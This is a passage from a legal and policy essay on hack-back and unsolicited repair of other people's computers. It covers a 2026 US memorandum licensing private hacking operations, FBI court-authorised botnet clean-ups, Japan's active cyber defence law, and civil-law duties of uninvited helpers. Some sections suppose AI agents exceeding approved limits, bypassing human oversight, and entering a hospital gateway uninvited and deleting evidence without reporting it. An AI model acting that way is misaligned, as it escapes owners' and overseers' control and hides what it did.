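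Graves's bill also limited the harm a victim could do. A victim would lose the defence by intentionally destroying other people's information on someone else's computer, recklessly causing physical injury or financial loss, or creating a threat to public health or safety. Intermediary computers, which attackers use but do not own, had extra protection. The victim could do the reconnaissance needed to trace an attack through one, but could not deliberately break into it. American owners could still sue for compensation.

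Several of the bill's limits applied only to intentional acts. A victim who acted against a dentist's hijacked computer, honestly mistaking it for the attacker's, might well have kept the defence to prosecution, leaving the dentist with only a civil claim.

None of this would have helped whoever repaired the hospital's gateway, because they were not the victim or working for the victim, and the gateway was not the attacker's computer. But the notice requirement is worth borrowing for uninvited repairs. If the repairer had notified the FBI first, the hospital's investigators could have asked the FBI who made the repair.

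### The memorandum of August 2026

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that allows private companies to break into foreign criminals' computers, but only on the government's behalf. The memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), puts the programme under the National Coordination Center (NCC). The NCC is part of the Homeland Security Task Force, which, as Aspen Digital points out, was created by a 2025 executive order on immigration. Two executive directors run the programme, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security.

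The companies may carry out two kinds of operation. A "cyber surveillance operation" means entering a system without the owner's permission, intending to collect information and remain undetected. A "cyber effects operation" means manipulating, disrupting or destroying systems or the information on them. The targets must be foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against the United States, its people or its interests.

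A company must pass vetting and sign a contract with one of the two departments before it can propose operations, using information from other businesses or from public agencies. The directors must review each proposal, consult each other and give written approval and direction before the company acts. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force under international law. The two departments can choose to require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

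Under the memorandum, a company that discovers activity outside the approved limits must stop, carry out "minimization procedures" (steps to limit what it keeps or passes on) and immediately notify the NCC, which notifies the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples are accidentally targeting an American, a system in the United States, or a system that an American controls. The words "such as" introduce these examples, so other mistakes may also count, but none of the examples covers a foreign bystander, like a dentist in Lyon whose computer the criminal group uses. The definition of a target also gives the dentist little protection, because it describes the group and not who owns the machines it uses.

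The programme relies on subsection (f) of the CFAA, which exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity of a law enforcement or intelligence agency. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, explain that close federal supervision seems designed to bring the companies' work within this exception. But no court has squarely decided whether it protects a private company working for an agency. Judges have had little occasion to interpret it because agencies have usually obtained court authorisation for clean-ups or worked with foreign partners. Cooper and Chertoff also note that the memorandum does not address state or foreign computer crime law. If the target is in Manchester, the UK's Computer Misuse Act still applies, and written approval from the US government is not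 consent from the person responsible for the computer.

A private defender acting alone gains nothing from the new programme. IANS's *When Companies Become Cyber Combatants* (2026) advises companies to tell their security teams that independent hacking back remains off limits. The memorandum allows participating companies to continue other lawful defensive operations but does not define them. This leaves open where offence ends and defence begins, a question many contractors were already asking in the spring, according to Defense One (2026).

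Hardy (2026) notes in *Missed the Marque* that CNN called the companies "cyber privateers". Privateers were private shipowners who held letters of marque, government licences to attack enemy vessels and keep what they captured. The US Constitution lets Congress grant such letters, and some members want to revive them for use against cybercriminals. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, which would let the President commission private parties to seize the people and property of criminal enterprises outside the United States.

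Schweikert's bill would require a bond, which the memorandum does not, but it is otherwise much looser. The holder of a letter could use "all means reasonably necessary" without seeking approval for each operation, whereas a company in the new programme needs a signature every time. Privateers also knew how they would be paid, but two months after the memorandum, DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that payment and protections for the companies were still unresolved.

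The detailed operating procedures were due by 11 October 2026, and the directors cannot approve any operation without them. As of early December, no public announcement of the procedures is known. They may exist unannounced, since the workflow and the rules for choosing targets must conform to a classified annex. Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta reported that the administration was still moving to appoint the programme's leaders.

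### Who could attribute, audit or contest an operation

Attribution should be easy inside the government because every operation under the programme will have a contract, a proposal and a written approval, a better record than any of the self-appointed repairers left. The machine's owner gets none of these records. No provision requires anyone to notify an affected owner, even after a mistake, and a surveillance operation is secret by definition. The intrusion would be unattributed to the Lyon dentist, and unacknowledged if the dentist suspected the Americans and the NCC declined to comment.

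The companies must report their activities to the NCC, and the directors must review each company at least once a year. This could work as an audit of the company if the company cannot secretly change its own records, which the White House text does not address. It is weaker as an audit of the programme, because operations take place on the government's behalf and under its direction, so the officials who review them are partly reviewing their own decisions. The directors' first report on the whole programme is due in February 2027. It goes to the homeland security adviser and the National Cyber Director, both White House officials, and does not have to be sent to Congress or published.

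Both departments have inspectors general who could still examine the programme, although the memorandum gives them no role. Nikita Shah and Emily Harding of CSIS, a Washington think tank, ask in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* which congressional committees have jurisdiction and whether parts of the programme could fall outside the remit of them all. They urge the White House to settle this with congressional leaders.

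An owner who wants to contest an operation has poor prospects. A standard clause at the end of the memorandum prevents it from creating any right enforceable against the United States or anyone else. The owner could try to sue the company under other law. Cooper and Chertoff think a company that goes beyond its approved operation faces a significant risk of such claims, because the Supreme Court recently held, in a case about the contractor Fluor, that contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct it did not order or authorise. But to bring that claim, the owner would need to know which company carried out the operation and what the directors had approved, and both facts are in files the owner has no right to see.

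### Whether an agent could get approval

An AI agent could work under these rules as long as people chose the targets. Because the directors approve a package rather than each step, a company could presumably list six servers and the permitted actions, then leave an agent to carry them out.

An autonomous defender could not work this way. If the agent reached the fourth server and found that the criminals had moved their files to a seventh, the company would need a new proposal, more coordination between the two departments, and another written approval before the agent could follow them. Blue-17, the imagined military agent that acted alone after twelve seconds, would have to wait for approval each time.

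The duty to stop also depends on somebody noticing the mistake. A person who finds a dentist's appointment book on what should be a criminal's server will probably realise that something is wrong, but an agent might not. If nobody is watching, the company may discover the error only when it reads the log the next day. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *License to Hack* that agents make operations more likely to exceed their limits, exposing companies to civil claims or the loss of their bond "at machine speed". Cooper and Chertoff add that an agent that bypasses its limits or human oversight is, by definition, outside government supervision. If so, the company could also lose the CFAA exception, which applies only if the work is the government's own.

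The memorandum requires the NCC to use automation to "streamline Program elements wherever appropriate", subject to the memorandum's other requirements. That could mean software that drafts proposals or checks whether two agencies are pursuing the same server. The provision doesn't clearly extend to autonomous hacking, and automation cannot replace the written approval. But it could make the approval much less meaningful. If software helped companies submit 200 proposals a day, a director working eight hours would have 2.4 minutes to review each one.

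### The dispute over private action

The administration bases its case on the size of the problem and the capacity of American companies. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Losses that large are a good reason to act, but they don't show how much crime private hacking would prevent.

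Shah and Harding argue that officials are overstretched, while some companies own vast infrastructure and have intelligence capabilities close to a state's. These companies could act quickly and at scale against ransomware gangs, high-volume fraudsters and scam compounds in East Asia. Shah and Harding suggest starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. They also want Congress to give participants blanket legal protection at first and review it after a year. That would reassure companies, but depending on its terms, it could take away bystanders' legal claims in the first year, before anyone knows how often companies hit the wrong machine.

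The argument that the police are too slow is much older. In a 2012 debate with the law professor Orin Kerr, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, argued that victims could not rely on the police to catch hackers. He thought the CFAA might already let victims follow their stolen data onto the thief's machine, because the data was still theirs. Kerr replied that authorisation has to come from the computer's owner, and that victims who hacked back would often hit innocent people. Kerr's reading of the statute is the more natural one, since the offence is accessing a computer without authorisation, and owning data doesn't give someone permission to access the computer where a thief has stored it.

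Even private action with a judge's approval can hurt bystanders. In June 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order to take over 22 web domains belonging to the company No-IP, to cut off criminals who were using its service to control malware. Microsoft meant to let legitimate traffic through, but a technical error knocked out service for many of No-IP's ordinary customers, millions of them by No-IP's account. Microsoft apologised and the two companies settled within weeks, which was possible because No-IP and its customers knew who had caused the outage.

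The other main worry is escalation. Lawyers at Steptoe warn in *Private Sector Hackers* that operations against criminals could provoke larger campaigns by the hostile states that work with them, and that companies could be among the targets. The danger is greatest where criminals and officials overlap, as they do in Russia, according to DiMolfetta's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (2026). The memorandum rules out operations only against groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or that work wholly under its direction, and it presumes that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that takes some orders from Moscow and otherwise steals for itself is therefore a permitted target. Shah and Harding read the exclusion more broadly than the text supports, as expressly forbidding operations against groups associated with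 states.

That presumption is probably meant to save time. Shah and Harding estimate that separating criminals from state hackers could take months of intelligence work, by which time the chance to act may have gone. The presumption lets officials approve an operation while still unsure, though this means sometimes hitting a foreign government's hackers by mistake. The programme's other safeguards of vetting, consultation between agencies and written approval should reduce mistakes, but they all take time, so the programme may be much slower than its supporters hope.

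It may also attract the wrong companies. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of companies large enough to make a difference will accept such poorly defined legal and operational risks. Smaller companies with less to lose may be more willing. If the departments ask for a $1 million bond, it would cover little of a hospital's losses from a week without its records.

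Much of this dispute has little bearing on an uninvited repair. An agent that fixes a hospital's gateway doesn't have to identify the attacker, so it can't misidentify one, and it is unlikely to provoke a foreign government. Yet Congress and the White House have put much more effort into permission to disrupt attackers' machines than into permission to repair victims' machines. The most likely explanation is that victims, unlike attackers, can agree to the work. Somebody could have telephoned the hospital to ask, but it isn't practical to contact the owners of several hundred thousand hijacked routers, so the authorities that repair machines on that scale have had to get permission from judges or legislators instead.

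## How public authorities repair other people's computers

In April 2021 the FBI entered hundreds of American email servers without asking their owners and deleted files that intruders had left. Technically, this was much like what Alexey had done to routers three years earlier. But the FBI had a judge's permission, copied each file before deleting it and announced the operation under its own name, so owners who objected at least knew whom to contact.

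### How a remote-search warrant works

The FBI gets this permission through a search warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. The warrant makes lawful an entry that would otherwise be a crime under the CFAA. Until 2016, a magistrate judge, the kind of federal judge who handles most warrants, could generally approve searches only within the judge's own district. The country has 94 judicial districts, and a botnet may have machines in all of them. The Justice Department argued that getting 94 warrants simultaneously would be impossible in practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024).

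Rule 41(b)(6)(B), added by amendment, lets one magistrate approve remote searches across the country. The FBI must be investigating the CFAA offence of damaging computers, and the machines it wants to search must already be damaged and located in at least five districts. Installing malware counts as damage because it impairs a machine's integrity, but an unexploited flaw does not. The amendment therefore lets the FBI clean up computers after a break-in, but not fix vulnerable ones beforehand.

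To get the warrant, a federal agent swears an affidavit showing probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the machines hold evidence of the crime or something used to commit it. The owners need not be suspects. When the FBI applied for a warrant in 2023, the Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* cited *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* for this point. In that 1978 Supreme Court case, police had searched a student newspaper's offices for photographs of other people's crimes. If the affidavit shows probable cause, the magistrate must issue the warrant, and agents usually have 14 days to use it.

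Rule 41 allows agents to search, seize and copy but does not mention repair, so the FBI treats malware as evidence and describes deleting it as seizing it. The 2023 warrant application went further and described changing a router's settings as seizing the router, because the change interferes with the owner's possession. This gives the FBI a legal basis for the fix, but the main legal question becomes whether there is evidence of a crime on the machine. The test for probable cause does not cover whether the fix is safe or leaves the owner better off. The FBI usually volunteers test results, but its February 2021 application concerning the Emotet botnet contained none.

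Agents must then make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant and a receipt. They can do this electronically, and they often ask internet providers to pass the notice on. A magistrate can delay the notice if telling people immediately might, for example, lead someone to destroy evidence. The delay is normally up to 30 days but can be longer if the facts justify it.

### From email servers to home routers

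The servers in the April 2021 operation ran Microsoft Exchange, which handles an organisation's email. Hackers had used flaws in it to plant web shells, small scripts that let an intruder run commands on a server through a web page. Microsoft disclosed the flaws and released patches in early March, and owners removed thousands of web shells, but hundreds left by one early group remained at the end of the month. In an affidavit attached to the Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), an FBI agent told the magistrate that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove the web shells because the files were hard to find or the owners lacked the skill.

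The FBI planned to open each web shell with its password, copy it, and send a command through it that would make the server delete the shell. Agents had tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group's Malicious Code* describes this as more aggressive than earlier operations, which had typically seized the attackers' control servers and stayed out of victims' systems.

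The FBI had asked to delay telling owners about the operation until 9 May if necessary, but it finished on 13 April and announced the operation the same day. It emailed owners whose addresses were public and asked providers to contact the rest. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021) warned that the FBI had not patched the flaws or looked for other malware, so an owner who missed the email could have been hacked again.

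Twelve days later police uninstalled Emotet, malware that criminals used to deliver other malware, including ransomware. The operation had begun in January, when a foreign police force replaced the malware on one of Emotet's servers with a police file. Infected computers downloaded the file as a routine update. It gave them new encryption keys and a list of police servers to contact, cutting them off from the criminals. According to the Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), police had identified about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, including more than 45,000 in the United States. About 2,000 American computers had received the file by 19 February.

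The FBI obtained American warrants only "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that it and the foreign police were acting jointly. The police software uninstalled Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's own clock. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, led the removal under criminal procedure. More than 50,000 systems had been contacting police servers by then. The BKA had left Emotet quarantined on the computers to collect evidence and identify affected users, so that those users could clean their computers fully.

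The American application of 22 February describes the new keys and server list in detail but does not describe a scheduled uninstall. If the file already contained the timer, the magistrate approved it without a full account, at least in that application, of what it would do. The security company Malwarebytes also found a small bug in the uninstaller, which removed the entries that started Emotet but failed to move the malware file, probably leaving an inactive file on many machines.

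In 2022 the FBI disrupted the Cyclops Blink botnet without entering most of the infected devices. The botnet, which American officials attributed to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, consisted of thousands of infected network devices and a smaller set of hijacked WatchGuard firewalls that relayed orders to them. Under a warrant of 18 March, agents removed the malware from those firewalls and closed the ports the GRU used to reach them. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* does not give the number of firewalls. The FBI had begun trying to warn owners before the public advisory of 23 February, and the court required it to notify the American owners of the firewalls it changed. Restarting a firewall reopened its ports, so an owner could easily undo that change, deliberately or by accident.

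The 2023 application concerned the KV botnet, which the FBI disrupted that December, announcing the operation in January 2024. Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using hundreds of American home and small-office routers, mostly Cisco and NetGear models too old for security updates, to hide where their attacks came from. The FBI sent the botnet's own command for deleting the malware, then changed settings to make reinfection harder. It asked to delay notice for up to 60 days, after which providers would forward a copy of the warrant. The public version of the affidavit redacts some of the changes, so a router owner could learn from it that the FBI had changed something to block the malware, but not exactly what.

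PlugX took much longer to remove. A hacking group paid by the Chinese government had used this malware to steal files. French police had gained access to a server that controlled one version of it, and that version had a self-delete command. Infected computers contacted the server at unpredictable times, so the FBI obtained nine successive warrants between 28 August 2024 and early January 2025. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation* reports that PlugX was deleted from about 4,258 American computers and networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that a security company's campaign sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 internet addresses in ten other countries. That is nearly 11 commands per address, perhaps because several infected machines shared an address or some caught PlugX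 again.

Reinfection is likely because PlugX also spreads on USB sticks, and none of the deletion steps listed in the Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* cleans them. The affidavit, for the ninth warrant, requested a delay in notice until 11 January 2025 because publicity might lead the hackers to change the malware. Someone whose computer the FBI cleaned on the first day may therefore have heard nothing for 136 days, and could have kept using an infected USB stick during that time.

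The most important operation of 2026 is probably Operation Masquerade, which the FBI announced on 7 April. The GRU had broken into TP-Link routers and changed their DNS settings, which determine where a router looks up the address of a website. This let the GRU send selected victims to fake login pages and steal their passwords. The FBI's commands collected evidence, made the routers take their DNS settings from the owner's internet provider again, and blocked the GRU's original way in. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* mentions routers in more than 23 states but gives no total. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that there were thousands, and that their owners did not know about the operation beforehand.

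Masquerade matters because it was closer to reconfiguring a household's router than to removing an intruder's program. For instance, a family that had chosen a DNS service to block pornography would have got its provider's default back, because the GRU had overwritten the original choice. Owners could restore their own settings through the router's web page or with a factory reset, and the FBI was working with providers to notify them. The Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes a later operation that removed malware from over 100 servers, again with court authorisation.

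### What one judge can check

A magistrate's approval protects owners. An FBI agent must first state under oath which machines the FBI will enter and what it will do there. The warrants expire, and they forbid agents to copy or change anything else. They also depend on the FBI sending much the same tested commands to every machine. If an autonomous defender devised a different fix for each router, nobody could test the fixes or describe them to a judge in advance.

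However, the magistrate hears only from the government. The FBI chooses the tests and reports the results, though it has sometimes had outside help, as it did from MIT Lincoln Laboratory in testing for Masquerade. A lawyer for the router owners might have asked which firmware versions the FBI had tested, or what would happen to a clinic that managed its equipment through a port the FBI planned to close. A magistrate can ask such questions too, but rarely has a technical expert to say which ones matter. No refusal of a botnet warrant is publicly known, perhaps because the applications were good or because refusals stay sealed.

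The case for secrecy during an operation is strong. While the FBI was removing another Chinese state-sponsored botnet in 2024, someone tried to stop it by flooding the FBI's systems with traffic, according to the Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. Warning thousands of owners would also have warned the hackers. But secrecy does not justify leaving the owners without a representative. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which also sits in secret, can appoint an outside lawyer to argue against the government. Rule 41 does not provide for such a lawyer in botnet cases, but one could be added without notifying the owners.

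Owners can object only afterwards, and their options are poor. They can reverse some of the changes or ask a court to return seized property, but getting malware back would not help them. If a careless repair breaks something, they can seek compensation under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the government is immune from claims over many discretionary decisions. In 2025 the Supreme Court revived a claim by a family whose house the FBI had raided by mistake, but left lower courts to decide whether that immunity applied. The government would probably claim the same immunity if a repair broke someone's router. An American owner who objected to the Emotet uninstall would presumably have had to complain to the German authorities.

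The records show who gave permission more clearly than they show what happened on each machine. After a search, law enforcement agents must give the magistrate an inventory of what they seized. This is not really an audit, because the agents write the inventory themselves and the magistrate does not inspect the machines.

*Active Cyber Defense* (Herpig, 2023) proposes that governments follow the norm "Don't just do it — explain it". The FBI largely follows it, although some of its explanations are incomplete.

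### Japan's standing commission

Japan has made a commission, instead of a judge, responsible for approving these operations. In May 2025 its parliament passed two laws on what the government calls active cyber defence. They allow specially designated police officers to enter a computer being used in a cyberattack and disable the attack, for example by deleting a program, if serious harm would otherwise follow. The police can also tell the computer's administrator to do this. The prime minister can order Japan's military, the Self-Defense Forces, to act jointly with the police against highly organised foreign attacks on government systems or critical infrastructure.

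The police or the military must normally get approval from the Cyber Communications Information Oversight Commission before entering a computer. The commission is independent, and the prime minister appoints its chair and four other members with the consent of both houses of the Diet. If there is no time to get approval, the police or the military may act first and notify the commission afterwards, and it can then recommend changes. The commission also reports to the Diet every year. If the computer is abroad, as many will be, officials must first consult the foreign minister.

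The Diet gave the government up to 18 months from the law's publication in May 2025 to bring these powers into force, and the government chose 1 October 2026. The timetable for collecting communications data to detect attacks runs into 2027. As of early December 2026, no operation under the new powers is publicly known, so nobody outside government can tell how demanding the commission is.

In principle, the commission has at least one advantage over a magistrate, because it can learn from one operation before approving the next, whereas a US prosecutor may take each botnet to a different court. It also has to consider whether an intervention is justified, not just whether a machine contains evidence. But like a magistrate, it decides without hearing from the affected owner, and the emergency exception could become the normal route, since attacks seldom leave much time. The figure to look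 for in the annual reports will be the share of operations that use the exception.

Japan's new powers are also aimed at machines being used in attacks, while the FBI's warrants cover machines that intruders have damaged. The two groups overlap heavily. A small business in Osaka whose hijacked server is relaying an attack would be both a source of the threat and a victim.

Germany's Interior Ministry has also drafted wider powers for the authorities. Herpig argues in *Position Statement* that the draft greatly expands their powers without fixing unclear responsibilities, weak coordination or a lack of transparency.

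### Whether telling owners is enough

All these powers rest on the assumption that telling owners about a problem will not get them to fix their machines in time. Researchers have tested this assumption, with mixed results.

The first large experiment followed Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites use to encrypt traffic. The flaw let anyone read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. About three weeks after it became public, Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned the internet for still-vulnerable servers and randomly divided the responsible network contacts into two groups. They emailed one group immediately and made the other wait. After eight days, the patching rate was 39.5 per cent in the group that got the email and 26.8 per cent in the other. The emails increased patching, but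 most of the servers in the emailed group remained vulnerable.

Heartbleed was front-page news, so emails about it may have worked unusually well. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) tested emails about three less famous problems: industrial control systems exposed to the internet, gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to amplify traffic floods. They varied the recipient, the level of detail, the language, and whether the message linked to an information page. Detailed emails sent directly to the network's listed contact worked best, and clearly better than sending nothing. Even so, most contacts did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only some of their machines, and reminders did not help.

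Home users are harder to reach than network administrators. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied 220 customers of a medium-sized internet provider whose devices were infected with Mirai, the malware that worried BrickerBot's author. Part of the study was a randomised trial in which the provider emailed one group, told another nothing, and put the third in a "walled garden", a quarantine that blocks normal internet access and shows customers instructions for cleaning up.

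Among quarantined customers, 92 per cent of infections were gone within 14 days. But between 58 and 74 per cent also disappeared among customers who had not been notified, in the control group and on two comparison networks, probably in part because restarting a device clears Mirai from its memory. Quarantine therefore added between 18 and 34 percentage points, while email alone made no observable difference. Only 5 per cent of the customers who got rid of Mirai were reinfected in the next five months, even though test devices in the laboratory were infected within minutes. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference.

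Many of the customers who got rid of the infection had misunderstood the problem. Some ran antivirus software on a laptop when the infected device was a camera. Being cut off apparently prompted them to try several things, and one of those, perhaps just unplugging everything, worked.

Quarantine is disruptive for someone who works from home, but the provider doesn't enter the customer's device, and the customer knows whom to call. Its main weakness is that providers have little reason to pay for it, because an infected camera mostly harms other people and angering a customer costs the provider money. Governments could require or subsidise quarantine, which might remove much of the need to enter home devices without consent.

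Authorities can also cut malware off from its operators without deleting it. On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with the FBI and other authorities, ran a sinkhole operation against the Sality botnet, diverting infected computers' communications away from the criminals. According to the Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation then worked with providers to find infected machines and help their owners. The malware stays on each computer until the owner removes it, so this approach still depends on notifying owners, but it makes a slow response less dangerous.

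The experiments support starting with notices, particularly detailed ones to professional administrators, and with quarantine for home users. They also suggest that the response to notices levels off fairly quickly. Owners whose Exchange servers still had web shells at the end of March 2021 had already had a month of warnings, and most of the devices originally infected with Cyclops Blink were still infected three weeks after the public advisory. Another round of emails would probably have achieved little, because most of the people who respond to warnings had already done so.

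Entry without consent is therefore easiest to justify when warnings have already failed and the remaining machines still endanger other people. It is harder to justify if the next restart will undo the fix, unless the aim is to break up a botnet and a few days are enough. But none of the experiments compared notices with entry. An agency could compare them by sending detailed notices to a random half of the owners and entering the other half's machines, then counting the infections and breakages in each group a month later.

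The evidence favours telephoning the hospital about its gateway. The hospital is easy to identify, has staff whose job is to deal with such problems, and has far more to lose than the owner of an old router. If nobody answers at 3 a.m. and intruders are about to encrypt the patient records, the justification for entering would be that there was no time to wait for an answer, not that few people respond to emails. That justification would lapse as soon as somebody at the hospital could take over.

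## What an uninvited helper owes the person helped

The idea that a stranger may step in during an emergency, but only until the owner can take over, is much older than computers. Suppose a storm damages a roof while the owner is abroad, and a neighbour hires a builder to cover the hole. The neighbour had no permission, but most legal systems in continental Europe would treat the neighbour and the owner almost as if they had made a contract, with duties on both sides. Lawyers call this doctrine *negotiorum gestio*, Latin for the management of affairs.

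Under the doctrine, anyone who takes charge of another person's affairs owes that person an account of what they did. A private operator therefore owes the hospital an explanation, a duty that Bovens's definition of accountability does not establish.

### Conditions and duties

According to Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, Roman law first let the owner demand an account from the helper, recover whatever the helper had acquired, and claim damages for mismanagement. It let the helper claim expenses only later. The emergency rescuer became the standard example of an uninvited helper in the nineteenth century.

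The German Civil Code currently governs uninvited help in sections 677 to 687, "Agency without specific authorisation". The Draft Common Frame of Reference, a model code, sets out the conditions for such help more fully in its Book V, "Benevolent intervention in another's affairs". The Draft was published as an academic text in *Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law* (von Bar, Clive and colleagues, 2009). No legislature has adopted it, so a court would not have to follow it.

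Under Book V, the helper must act mainly to benefit the owner and must have a reasonable ground for acting. A helper lacks that ground if they pass up a reasonable chance to find out what the owner wants, or if they should know that the owner would object. The owner can make up for the missing ground by approving the act afterwards. Jansen adds that where lawyers take emergencies as the model, they limit the doctrine to preventing harm, because nobody has to tolerate interventions that are merely useful. Under that limit, securing a gateway that attackers are already exploiting is easier to justify than securing a router whose flaw nobody has yet used.

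While acting, the helper must take care and follow the owner's actual or likely wishes. Section 681 of the German code requires the helper to notify the owner as soon as feasible and, unless delay would be dangerous, to wait for the owner's decision. Book V has similar rules and also forbids the helper from stopping halfway without good reason. Afterwards, the helper must report to the owner and hand over anything obtained while helping. In the hospital's case, that would include any copy the agent had saved of the foothold or of a patient file.

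A helper who meets these duties may still be prosecuted. German computer crime law applies regardless of motive, and the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), Germany's computing society, criticizes it for this.

### Who pays the helper

A helper who meets the conditions can claim reasonable expenses. Book V also lets a professional helper charge the usual rate for the work. But a helper who did not intend to ask for money at the time is not entitled to payment under either text, and an operator who left no name presumably had no such intention.

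If professionals are paid for unrequested work, people can owe money for services they never ordered. Jansen reports that French and German judges became less generous to professional helpers partly because of people who searched for heirs without being asked. An agent could provide unrequested services on a far larger scale. If 100,000 router owners each owed $152, the average cost of a task in DARPA's contest, the total would be $15.2 million.

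Common-law courts, such as those in England and the United States, are warier of the uninvited helper. In an 1886 English case about an insurance premium, Lord Justice Bowen wrote that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". The courts make exceptions, for example for a doctor who treats an unconscious patient. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions another, agency of necessity, which gives someone legal authority to act for another person without that person's consent, but only in narrow circumstances. Sheehan argues in *Negotiorum Gestio* that English courts' habit of calling such helpers "officious" is misleading, because English law lets some of them recover their expenses and losses.

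The common law does not recognise an independent set of obligations arising from benevolent intervention, according to the publisher's description of *Benevolent Intervention in Another's Affairs*, a volume on the European rules. This matters more to the hospital than the disagreement about expenses. A German hospital could demand a report simply because the operator had intervened, while an English or American one would generally need another legal basis, such as a claim for damage.

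### Necessity and the damaged dock

The common law is more developed on necessity, the defence that an act was needed to prevent a greater harm. Private necessity covers someone who uses another person's property to save themselves, a few other people or their belongings. Public necessity covers action to protect the community, such as demolishing a house to stop a fire spreading through a city.

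The leading case on paying for damage done out of private necessity is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, decided by the Supreme Court of Minnesota in 1910. The steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth on 27 November 1905 when a storm began. The wind reached fifty miles an hour and no tug would come, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court found that the crew had acted prudently but that the shipowner still had to pay.

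The majority reasoned that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had flung a disabled ship at the dock. But the crew had deliberately saved the ship in a way that damaged the dock. The majority compared this to a starving man taking food, who does nothing morally wrong but should still pay for it when he can. Two judges dissented because they thought the damage was an unavoidable accident, and that a dock owner who contracts to take in ships accepts that risk. The hospital had no contract with the operator, so the argument about contracts would not help the operator much.

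Necessity also limits what an owner may do to keep a stranger out. In an earlier case, *Ploof v. Putnam*, a boat took shelter at a private dock during a storm, the dock owner's employee untied it, and a Vermont court held the owner liable for the resulting damage. If that rule applied to computers, a hospital might have to tolerate an agent that was preventing a disaster. But staff who see an unknown program altering the gateway cannot tell whether it is helping, and it would be unreasonable to blame them for disconnecting it.

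Courts disagree about whether public necessity requires payment. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), California's Supreme Court held that an official who blew up a house to stop a San Francisco fire owed its owner nothing. The Minnesota judges assumed that the public must pay for what it takes, even in an emergency.

*Vincent* fits some interventions better than others. The shipowner used someone else's property to save its own, whereas the agent in the hospital example altered the hospital's gateway to protect the hospital. The example would be closer to *Vincent* if the operator had disabled the gateway because intruders were using it to attack the operator's own company. Even then, the operator could point out that the danger came from the hospital's machine, a situation the Minnesota court expressly distinguished from the case before it. Janit0r, who destroyed insecure cameras to keep them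 out of botnets, could have made the same argument, though destroying a camera is hard to justify if blocking its connections would have been enough.

The European draft defines necessity more strictly. It limits what the helper owes to "reasonable recompense" only if the helper damaged property to save someone from imminent danger to life, body, health or liberty, and had no other way to do so. This would cover damage done to protect patients, but not damage done to protect a shop's website from a traffic flood.

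### The hospital repair in three versions

If the repair succeeds, the hospital may have no loss to claim for, but under civil law the operator still owes it notice and an account. The hospital needs both because the foothold was evidence of a break-in. In the European Union, an organisation normally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it. By deleting the foothold and not reporting it, the agent made the hospital less likely to learn that somebody might have copied its patient records. If the intruder returned a week later with stolen passwords, the hospital could argue that the operator's silence had increased the risk, which is a ground for liability under Book V.

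In another version, the agent closes a port that the laboratory uses to send test results to the wards. Doctors work without results until 9 a.m., and the hospital postpones operations at a cost of €200,000. Whether the operator must pay depends on how careless it was and which rules apply. Under section 680 of the German code, a helper trying to ward off danger is liable only for intent or gross negligence, so after an ordinary mistake the hospital bears the whole loss. Under Book V, the helper is also liable for ordinary carelessness, but a court can reduce the award in view of the helper's reasons for acting. If the agent took every reasonable care, the hospital would get nothing under either text.

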